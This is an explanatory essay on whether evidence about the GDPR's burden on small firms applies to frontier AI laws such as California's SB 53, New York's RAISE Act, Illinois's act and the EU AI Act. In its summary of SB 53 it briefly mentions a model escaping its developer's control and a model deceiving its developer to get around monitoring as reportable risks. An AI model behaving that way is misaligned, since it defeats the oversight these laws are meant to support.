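# Do findings on the GDPR's costs apply to AI laws that bind only a few large developers?

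## What the GDPR evidence is asked to show about AI law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. Since May 2018 it has governed almost every organisation that handles information about people in the EU, from Google to a dental practice. Economists who studied its effects found that small firms and new entrants lost the most, while a few of the largest technology companies gained market share.

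Legislators have since turned to AI safety, particularly the risk that a highly capable model contributes to a catastrophe. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their main duties on a few very large developers. Opponents of such laws can argue that the GDPR hurt small firms and entrants, so AI safety laws will too. If they are right, a law aimed at the leading AI companies would shield those companies from competition, but if they are wrong, legislators who believe them would have a bad reason not to regulate those companies.

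*GDPR and constraints for AI startups*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, an American free-market think tank, provides part of this reasoning. It describes a survey of AI start-ups in which about 70 per cent of firms had created a new role to deal with the GDPR and about three quarters had deleted data. It offers the European experience as a case study for US legislators who were drafting privacy laws, so the comparison is close. Applying the evidence to AI law requires a further claim, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*. It argues that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, raise compliance burdens even for small developers with no ties to those states. Together, the two sources complete the argument from the GDPR's costs to the costs of AI laws.

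The usual reply is that these laws exempt start-ups. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the bill passed, opposes the bill and argues that its costs outweigh its benefits for companies of every size. But it concedes that the exemption for small developers may keep the law from protecting established companies against competition, and could draw newcomers into very large training runs. In testimony to Canadian legislators published on openparliament.ca, the economist Avi Goldfarb accepted that the GDPR had reduced innovation and helped the largest companies. He declined to extend that finding to a Canadian bill on privacy and AI because he thought its drafters had considered small businesses, though he did not claim that the bill exempted them outright. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a much broader objection, disputing that regulation slows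 AI and arguing that well-designed rules often speed up development.

As Goldfarb's position shows, a person can accept every GDPR study and still reject the forecast, because the disagreement is over whether findings about one law apply to another. Applying them is justified when whatever caused the effect is present in both laws. Judging that requires knowing what the GDPR makes a small firm do.

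### What the GDPR requires of a small firm

Under the GDPR, a company of twenty people that sells kitchen equipment online to customers in several EU countries needs a legal basis every time it uses personal data. Consent is only one of six possible bases, although Silicon Continent, a newsletter by a former member of the European Parliament, and Reason Foundation both describe the GDPR as requiring it. The company can use an address to deliver an order because its contract with the customer requires delivery, and it can keep invoices because tax law requires it to. It may collect only the data it needs, use them only for the purpose it stated, and keep them no longer than that purpose requires.

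The shop must also keep a written record of what data it holds, why, who receives them and when it will delete them. Customers may ask to see, correct or erase their data, and the shop normally has a month to respond. Each outside company that handles data for the shop, such as the web host, the payroll service or the firm that sends the newsletter, is a "processor", and the shop needs a contract with each one that includes terms the GDPR prescribes. If someone steals the customer database, the shop must notify the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the customers.

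Fines for the most serious violations can reach 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For a small firm the maximum is therefore €20 million, which may be many times its yearly sales. Regulators must keep fines proportionate and do not fine small firms anything close to that, but a cautious owner who takes legal advice will be told the maximum.

The GDPR applies to firms outside the EU, including those in Toronto or Seoul, if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It also has no revenue floor, so Reason Foundation is mistaken when it repeats the survey researchers' statement that some firms with less than $1 million in revenue are exempt.

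The GDPR gives smaller firms only narrow relief. *Targeted modifications of the GDPR*, a notice from the board of Europe's privacy regulators (the EDPB), describes the main measure, which exempts organisations with fewer than 250 employees from record-keeping. According to PPC Land's *GDPR relaxes record-keeping for companies under 750 employees*, the exemption applies only if the processing is occasional and involves no special categories of data, such as health information. A shop that runs a payroll every month and emails its customers every week is not processing data occasionally, so it still has to record those activities. According to *Proposed changes to the GDPR under Omnibus IV*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, the other measures for small and medium firms are in the articles on codes of conduct and certification. Those articles ask the people who draw up such schemes to consider the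 needs of smaller firms, but they don't exempt any firm from a duty.

In November 2026 the European Parliament voted to extend the GDPR's record-keeping exemption to firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, though obligations remain for high-risk activities (Le Monde Informatique, *RGPD*, 2026). As of 27 November, the Council, which represents the member states, still had to formally adopt the change (European Parliament, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The basic duties stay as they were (První zprávy, *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky*, 2026). The change does not alter the existing evidence, because the economists studied a law that applied to small firms nearly in full.

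### Fixed costs, variable costs and thresholds

Some of the shop's compliance costs hardly depend on its size. It needs one privacy notice, one procedure for breaches and somebody who understands the rules, whether it has two thousand customers or two million. These are its fixed compliance costs. Its variable compliance costs grow with its sales, users or data. Answering customers' requests is a variable cost because more customers send more requests.

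Only the fixed part of compliance costs inherently favours large firms. If F is the fixed cost, S is annual sales and v is the variable cost per euro of sales, then a firm spends F/S + v of each euro of sales on compliance. F/S shrinks as sales grow, while v is the same for every firm. A fixed cost of €50,000 takes up 5 per cent of revenue at a firm with sales of €1 million, but 0.005 per cent at a firm with sales of €1 billion. Silicon Continent compares the GDPR to a rule that everyone who bakes cookies must buy a million-dollar machine, which Google can afford but the local bakery cannot.

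Now suppose the rule covers only bakeries above a certain size. The local bakery buys no machine, so its F is zero. A law whose duties begin only above a stated size is called a threshold law. For AI, legislators have mostly measured size by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its outputs, and the number of operations roughly indicates how large and expensive the effort was. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The RAISE Act uses the same two figures, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. The EU's AI Act is only partly a threshold law, since it has a compute threshold for its strictest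 rules on models but also imposes many duties unrelated to compute.

An AI law that binds only large developers can still raise costs for smaller companies. These companies may buy access to AI models from the large developers, who can raise their prices to cover the cost of compliance.

### How economists measured the effects

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a law covers with the change over the same period in a group that it does not cover. As an invented example, suppose investors closed 100 venture deals a month in the EU and 200 in the United States before the GDPR, and 90 and 220 afterwards. European deals fell by 10 per cent, while American deals rose by 10 per cent. If European deals would also have risen by 10 per cent without the law, its effect was minus 20 percentage points, which is the European change minus the American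 one. In the real comparison, by Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States, according to Silicon Continent.

The comparison isolates the law's effect only if the two groups were on the same trend beforehand and nothing else pushed them apart when the law took effect. The GDPR also affected the comparison group. American start-ups with European users had to comply, which makes the measured gap too small. Some investors moved their money from European start-ups to American ones, which lowered the European figure and raised the American one, making the gap too large.

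A more important limitation for predictions about AI law is that the GDPR took effect all at once, so a comparison between Europe and America measures the combined effect of the records, the contracts, the limits on data and the fear of fines. The 26.1 per cent figure doesn't show which of these were responsible. Anyone who wants to apply it to SB 53, which contains few of these elements, needs other evidence, such as which kinds of firm lost most or what firms changed in response.

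### A test for each finding

*Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking* (Wolff, Lehr and Yoo, 2024) compares the GDPR with the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, on whom each covers, how far each relies on firms to assess their own risks, what penalties each carries and how much technical knowledge enforcement takes. The comparison is mainly about whether regulators can make such laws work. Forecasting economic harm requires a narrower analysis of each finding, to establish what caused it, whether an AI law that binds only a few large developers contains the same cause and, if so, who bears the cost.

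The kitchen shop's paperwork burden comes from a fixed compliance cost that the GDPR places on the shop itself. SB 53 places no such cost on a shop that has never trained a large model, so the finding does not transfer directly. But if the shop answers customers with a chatbot built on another company's model, it is a deployer, meaning a business that uses an AI system in its own work or service without having trained the underlying model. The model's developer may be subject to SB 53 and may recover its costs through its customers. Pass-through is the share of a regulated firm's added cost that reaches its customers in prices, contract terms or lost service. The shop would be almost unaffected if pass-through were small, but a large pass-through would bring back part of the burden that SB 53's threshold spared it.

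A finding that fails the test does not support the prediction. The AI law may still be harmful, because a threshold law can do damage in ways the GDPR never did. *Out of Control* suggests as much and warns that thresholds can distort how firms grow.

Four causes account for most of what researchers have attributed to the GDPR, and they overlap.

The most obvious cost is the overhead of staff time, legal advice and new procedures. Start-ups that created a new role to handle the GDPR had this cost.

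A law can deter entry and investment before a firm has spent anything on compliance. A founder who expects trouble may never start a company, and an investor may put the money elsewhere. These expectations can also affect firms that the law exempts. Reason Foundation reports that investors want even very small start-ups, which it describes as exempt from the GDPR, to meet the GDPR's standard because they are expected to grow quickly. The GDPR has no such exemption, but the same pressure could act on a start-up that is below a real threshold and hopes to cross it.

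The GDPR also shifted business towards large suppliers. After it took effect, websites used fewer outside technology companies and were more likely to keep the biggest ones, according to work by Garrett Johnson and colleagues described in Silicon Continent. Because the websites were managing their own legal risk, a small supplier could lose customers even if it complied fully and at little cost.

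Restrictions on the product itself are separate from paperwork. Silicon Continent describes a small Spanish company that kept a database of 300,000 business contacts. On the day the GDPR began to apply, the number it could use fell to 15,000, because it needed explicit consent. Spending more on compliance would not have restored the other 285,000. The AI start-ups that deleted data suffered the same kind of loss, and very large companies can too. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that privacy rules have delayed the European release of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. When a developer holds back a model, customers of all sizes have to do without it.

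## Whom the frontier AI laws bind and what they require

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, imposes its full set of duties only on companies above both a training-compute threshold and a revenue threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its main compute threshold at a tenth of the states' level, has no revenue threshold, and imposes a basic set of duties on developers far below its main threshold. "A law that binds only a few large developers" is therefore a fair description of what the three states have enacted, but not of the EU's rules.

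### California's two tiers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a foundation model as one that was trained on a broad data set, produces general output and can be adapted to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model, or who has begun training one and intends to use that much computing power, so the law can bind a company before its model is finished.

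A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if its revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million. All other frontier developers, including those with no revenue, have a lighter set of duties.

The lighter duties mostly concern disclosure. When the developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report giving the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Publishing these facts in a model card, the technical document that accompanies a release, meets this requirement. The developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also must not silence or punish safety staff who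 report a serious danger or a violation of the Act.

A large frontier developer must do all of this and write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework covers ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it uses outside evaluators. The company must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and it must normally send the state another summary every three months about risks from models it uses internally. It must also give safety staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who uses the channel, and share the results with directors every quarter.

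Catastrophic risk here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

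Under SB 53, the developer writes its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer fails to follow it. The law sets no safety standard for models and bans no release. A developer that promises less has less to carry out, so part of the burden is its own choice, although it must still address all ten subjects in public. The GDPR did not give the Spanish company with the contact database that choice.

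The duty to report incidents is also narrow, so a developer may go for years without having anything to report. A developer must report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training) or a loss of control over a model only if it results in death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer must report it even if no one is injured, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about.

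Only large frontier developers face the Act's civil penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue just over $500 million, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report faces no civil penalty under the Act, although its employees can sue it for retaliation.

### What New York and Illinois added

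Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's client alert *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced most of the act's text with California's definitions and duties, including both thresholds. These amendments take effect on 1 January 2027.

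Most of the remaining differences between New York's law and California's add to the burden on developers. New York gives a frontier developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where California gives 15 days. Its penalties rise to $3 million for a second or later violation. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contacts before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the fine for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. A new office in the Department of Financial Services receives the filings and may write further reporting rules. New York's law is less demanding in two respects, since it omits California's protections for whistleblowers and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

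The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as the third part of what looks like a deliberately coordinated set. The act adopts New York's 72-hour deadline, penalties and disclosure statement, and restores the whistleblower protections. It also requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year.

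The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor has a right to see unredacted documents, but the company may require that they be read on its premises and not copied. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. No other American jurisdiction requires such an audit of AI developers.

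The Illinois law also takes effect in stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the law's general effective date and 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit requirements. At one point it also gives 2028 for transparency and incident reports, but the Act applies the later date only to the framework and audit. The firm describes the anonymous reporting channel, with its monthly and quarterly updates, as an improvement on California's law, although SB 53 contains the same requirement.

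New York and Illinois both charge the cost of administering their laws to large frontier developers in pro rata shares, but neither statute specifies how to calculate the shares. If the agencies divide the bill equally, it is a fixed compliance cost, and a company with $600 million in revenue pays as much as one with $60 billion. If they divide it in proportion to revenue, it is a variable cost and favours no company. Under either method, each company pays more if fewer companies exceed both thresholds.

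Because the leading developers offer their models nationwide, they will in practice meet the strictest version of each duty: the deadline set by New York and Illinois, Illinois's audit, and the whistleblower rules of California and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a de facto national standard. More states may join, since *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among those that follow the same approach. A federal rule could replace some of these state duties. California and New York may accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of their own, while Illinois would accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act if that standard also required audits.

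### The European rules reach further down

The EU's AI Act also has two tiers of rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The lower tier covers every company that places such a model on the EU market. These companies, which the Act calls providers, must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training content. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

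The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. This compute threshold is a thousandth of the one in SB 53. A start-up can cross it with a model far from the frontier, and must then complete paperwork whatever its revenue.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. A provider may argue that a model above this threshold poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on other evidence, such as the model's capabilities or the number of businesses that use it. The American state laws have no equivalent of either provision.

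The provider of an upper-tier model must evaluate it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show compliance, sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. These duties go beyond disclosure. A California developer must describe its approach to mitigating catastrophic risk and then follow it, whereas a European provider has a legal duty to mitigate systemic risks, which the Commission can enforce against it directly.

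Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the GDPR, the fixed sum sets the maximum for a small firm. The Act's recitals call for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, but do not exempt them from either tier.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: AI Safety Measures Act | EU: AI Act, general-purpose models |
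|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | About 10^23 for the basic tier; above 10^25, presumed systemic risk |
| Revenue line for full duties | Over $500 million with affiliates in the previous year | Over $500 million with affiliates in the previous year | Over $500 million with affiliates in the previous year | None |
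| Duties in the lower tier | Short transparency report; no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; incident reports; whistleblower protection | As in California, without whistleblower protection | As in California | Technical documentation; information for businesses building on the model; copyright policy; summary of training content |
| Further duties in the upper tier | Published framework; risk summaries; anonymous reporting channel | Published framework; risk summaries; disclosure statement; share of the state's costs | Published framework; risk summaries; anonymous channel; disclosure statement; share of the state's costs; annual independent audit | Evaluation and adversarial testing; risk mitigation; cybersecurity; incident reports |
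| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, large developers only; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
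| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |

### Which companies are above the lines

The evidence that these laws bind a particular company is strongest for Anthropic and OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* lists both among the firms that the Illinois law covers. Illinois uses the same two thresholds as California and New York, so those states' laws would cover both firms too. The list is a newspaper's reading of the law and has no official standing. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (September 2025) adds a little evidence from a legislature, as it describes Anthropic as a frontier model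 developer and records the company's support for the bill.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each have revenue far above $500 million, so each becomes a large frontier developer with the first model it trains above 10^26 operations. Outsiders have a harder time establishing whether a given model is above that number, because developers often don't disclose their training compute. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year and to consider whether people outside the company could verify who is covered.

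New York and Illinois will each have to publish the names of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. New York has opened its registration, with a deadline of 1 January 2027, and on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The lists will include only companies that have registered, which may be fewer than those that should. California keeps no register, but its large frontier developers have to publish their frameworks, and a company that publishes one to comply with SB 53 is in effect identifying itself as a large frontier developer.

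In Europe, the clearest public sign so far of which companies are bound is the list of signatories to the code of practice. By August 2025 they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. A signature does not prove that a company has such a model, but xAI's choice of that chapter alone suggests it thought it might need it. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

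### How California's scope narrowed

SB 53 followed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required frontier developers to write safety protocols before training began, build in the ability to shut a model down, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee the field. Newsom agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he convened a group of experts to advise on them.

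The bill that followed dropped the ban, the shutdown requirement and the board. In early July 2025 it still applied in full to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million, which its analysis for the hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), had proposed "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". The same amendments added annual audits, which would have begun in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

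By September, the bill had a revenue threshold of $500 million and no longer required audits. The maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general could no longer change by regulation who counts as a large developer. Instead, the Department of Technology would make recommendations to the legislature. The July version had required developers to report theft of a model's weights even if no one was harmed, but now they had to report it only if it caused death or injury.

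The committee's September analysis gives a different reason for these later changes, the need "to address opposition concerns", and does not mention start-ups when explaining them. The opponents it lists are business associations. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress were against the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. Concern for start-ups explains why California has a revenue threshold, but it is a weaker explanation for the move to $500 million. That move helped companies with annual revenue between $100 million and $500 million, and for most of them a single compliance officer is not a serious expense. The enacted law's findings nevertheless state the legislature's aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

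Although California ended up requiring less of middle-sized developers, it required slightly more of the smallest. Under the July amendments, a developer above the compute threshold with revenue below $100 million would have had no duties, because every duty in the bill fell on large developers. The September version created the lighter tier and put these smaller developers in it.

### Revenue and the ability to pay

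SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to keep the law's upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers. Revenue is an imperfect measure of resources, particularly in an industry where investors may fund years of research before a company sells anything.

A hypothetical laboratory that has raised $3 billion, sells $40 million worth of services a year and trains a model using more than 10^26 operations would be a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. It would have to publish the short transparency report, but it would need no framework and, in Illinois, no auditor. If the full set of duties would have cost it $1 million a year, that would be 2.5 per cent of its sales but about 0.03 per cent of the capital it has raised. Measured by sales, it would be among the overburdened small firms in the GDPR studies. F/S is a reasonable measure of the burden on the kitchen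 shop, which pays for compliance out of its sales, but it greatly exaggerates how hard it would be for the laboratory to pay, because the laboratory can also use its capital.

The exemption may still be sensible if the aim is to spare new competitors every avoidable cost. It fits less well with the aim of preventing catastrophes, since a model's capacity to help with a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's sales. The California legislature partly conceded this when it found that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

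New York's RAISE Act, as first passed, would have covered a rich laboratory even if its revenue was low. It applied to models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A company that has spent $100 million on one model was able to raise that money, whatever the source, and a compliance cost of $1 million would add at most 1 per cent to that bill. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that lawmakers agreed to replace this test with the $500 million revenue threshold when Hochul signed the bill. The change brought New York into line with California. That is a good reason for the states to share a measure, but it doesn't show that revenue is the better one.

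Revenue is still a practical measure, because a company knows last year's figure before it starts a training run, while the cost of training depends on chip prices and on how the company accounts for hardware it already owns. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology should favour definitions that are simple to apply and let developers learn early whether they are covered, and revenue does well on both counts.

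The rule on affiliates produces the opposite result. The law adds the developer's gross revenue from all sources to that of its affiliates, which are any people or companies that control the developer, are controlled by it or share a controlling owner with it. A laboratory of 40 people with no sales is therefore a large frontier developer if it trains a model above the compute line and a carmaker with $20 billion in revenue controls it. Counting the carmaker's revenue is defensible as a measure of resources, since the parent can pay, but the laboratory's tier then depends on who controls it. If it had raised the same money from 20 funds, none of which controlled it, it would stay in the lighter tier. The carmaker's other subsidiaries remain outside the law unless they train frontier models themselves.

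Under the AI Act, neither laboratory's sales nor its ownership would determine its tier. A start-up with no revenue that places a model trained with more than 10^25 operations on the EU market has the same duties as Google and faces a maximum fine of at least €15 million. Of the positions developers are in under these four laws, this start-up's is the most similar to the kitchen shop's under the GDPR.

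## Fixed compliance costs and firm size under the GDPR

Economists usually explain the GDPR's heavier effect on small firms by its fixed compliance costs. The calculation is the one behind the bakery example, written here with R for a firm's annual revenue:

Compliance cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

Suppose that the fixed cost F is €100,000 and the variable rate v is 0.2 per cent. These figures are hypothetical. A firm with €1 million in revenue then spends 10.2 per cent of it on compliance, while a firm with €1 billion in revenue spends only 0.21 per cent.

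| Annual revenue | Fixed part (F/R) | Variable part (v) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 10% | 0.2% | 10.2% |
| €10 million | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| €50 million | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| €500 million | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.22% |
| €1 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.21% |

Most of the difference disappears long before a firm becomes large. The two parts are equal at €50 million in revenue, and further growth can save a firm at most 0.2 per cent of its revenue. A fixed cost of this size seriously handicaps a very small firm, but it gives a company with €100 billion in revenue almost no advantage over one with €500 million.

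Whether this describes the GDPR depends on how much of the law's cost is fixed and on whether v is the same for firms of every size, as the formula assumes.

### How much of the cost is fixed

In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues divide the GDPR's costs into fixed and variable costs. The fixed costs include mapping the data a firm holds, training its staff and setting up systems to handle requests. The variable costs include keeping the data secure, assessing the risks of each new data project and bearing the liability for breaches.

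Some compliance costs, such as employing a data protection officer to oversee compliance, are hard to classify as fixed or variable. This cost seems fixed, but 18 per cent of the 370 organisations in one survey had appointed more than one officer. The GDPR requires an officer only at public bodies and at organisations whose core business involves monitoring people, or processing sensitive data, on a large scale, so many small firms, probably including the kitchen shop, don't need one.

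Larger firms tend to receive larger GDPR fines. Of the 1,730 published fines that Demirer and colleagues collected, a quarter were below €2,000 and went to small businesses, while Meta's was €1.2 billion.

Surveys of total spending suggest a mixture of fixed and variable costs. Estimates run from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies. Both groups would pay the same if the cost were entirely fixed, and if it were entirely variable, their spending would differ by as much as their revenues, which is usually much more than the factor of 40 between these estimates. However, the estimates come from different surveys, and a business that can spend $1.7 million on privacy compliance is not small in the way the kitchen shop is.

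Research on American regulation in general also suggests that the compliance burden does not simply fall as firms grow. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) uses occupational data to estimate the share of the wage bill spent on compliance work between 2002 and 2014. The share rises with workplace size, peaks at around 500 employees and then declines. Economies of scale can explain the decline but not the rise. Exemptions for small employers may partly explain the rise. Federal family leave law, for example, covers private employers only if they have at least 50 employees. The GDPR has hardly any exemptions of this kind, so the American pattern is probably a poor guide to its effects. It is a better guide to the effects of threshold laws, under which the smallest firms pay nothing and a fixed cost is largest, relative to firm size, for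 firms just above the threshold.

### The cost of using data

The most detailed evidence on the GDPR and firm size concerns a variable cost. Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data each customer stored and how much computing it bought each month. They compared about 16,000 firms that used data centres only in Europe with about 16,000 that used them only in the United States, allowing for differences in industry and earlier cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. In the second year after it took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and used 15 per cent less computation, relative to the American ones. The European firms had not necessarily deleted data, since slower growth in their storage would also produce a gap.

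To turn these changes into a cost, the researchers treated the GDPR as a tax on data. If a firm pays its provider a price p for storage, the law makes it act as if the price were (1 + λ)p, where λ covers the extra security, the records, the requests and the risk of fines. A firm that faces a higher λ should use less data for each unit of computation. Writing C for computation, D for data, and p_C and p_D for their prices, the relationship is:

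log(C/D) = constant + σ log(p_D/p_C) + σ log(1 + λ) + other differences between firms and industries

σ measures how easily firms can substitute computation for data. Estimates based on differences in cloud prices are low, between 0.32 and 0.44, which means that firms need both and cannot easily replace one with the other. With σ at 0.4, a 22 per cent rise in the cost of data (λ) raises the ratio of computation to data by only about 8 per cent. A modest shift in that ratio therefore implies a large rise in the cost of data.

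The average λ was 22.4 per cent. Across five groups of firms sorted by number of employees, the average fell steadily from 29 per cent among the smallest firms to 14 per cent among the largest.

This strongly supports the claim that the GDPR weighed more on small firms, but not the usual explanation, which is fixed costs. The method cannot detect fixed costs, because a cost that doesn't change with the amount of data a firm holds gives the firm no reason to hold less. Instead, v was higher for small firms. Demirer and colleagues suggest that larger firms have better resources for complying. For instance, a large firm can buy software that answers customers' requests and spread its price over thousands of requests. In a survey they cite, 64 per cent of companies handled such requests entirely by hand. A law can therefore favour large firms even if all its duties grow with the amount of data,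 as long as larger firms can do each unit of work more cheaply.

The GDPR raised production costs only slightly. Data made up 23 per cent of the average firm's spending on data and computation, so spending on the two rose by only 3.9 per cent. That spending was about 12 per cent of production costs at software firms and 3 per cent at manufacturers. Production costs therefore rose by 0.62 per cent in software, 0.16 per cent in services and 0.08 per cent in manufacturing. If small and large software firms spend similar shares of their budgets on data, the gap in λ between the smallest and the largest comes to roughly 0.4 per cent of production costs, a disadvantage that would rarely decide whether a firm survives.

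These figures leave out fixed costs, and the sample omits the firms that those costs are most likely to have harmed. It includes only firms that were steady cloud customers before the GDPR, and the cost estimates cover only those that remained so afterwards. Start-ups that closed in 2018 or never opened are therefore missing, and other researchers have had to look for those losses in app stores and venture funding. The sample also excludes multinationals, so the "largest" firms in the study do not include companies such as Google.

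In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 critical review, Martin and von Grafenstein reject the estimate of the cost of data. They were responding to an earlier version that put the increase at 20 per cent, but most of their objections are to the method. The GDPR regulates computation on personal data as well as its storage, so they see no reason to think it made storage more expensive relative to computation. They also find it implausible that manufacturers reduced their storage most, by 40 per cent, when software and service companies handle more personal data. They suspect the American boom in AI investment, which began at about the same time, accounts for much of the gap in cloud use.

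The revised paper answers some of these objections. If the GDPR also made computation more expensive, the method would understate the rise in the cost of data. The researchers cite evidence that American manufacturers use data heavily, but they have nothing comparable for Europe. The AI boom is a more serious problem for the figures of 26 and 15 per cent, because the comparison assumes that European firms would otherwise have kept pace with American ones. It is less of a problem for λ, since AI work uses a great deal of computation, and if it raised computation faster than storage in the United States, the estimate of λ would be too low. The difference between small and large European firms is also harder to attribute to events in America. Still, nobody observes λ directly, and about 15 per cent of the estimates for individual firms were negative, which the researchers attribute mainly to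 noise.

### Profits and sales

Company accounts give better evidence of overhead. In *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) studied about 277,000 patent-holding firms in 31 countries from 2011 to 2020. They measured each industry's exposure to the GDPR by the share of its output sold to EU consumers in 2010, then compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones before and after 2018. They excluded European firms from the main analysis because the law's effect on those firms would have been hard to separate from other changes in the European economy.

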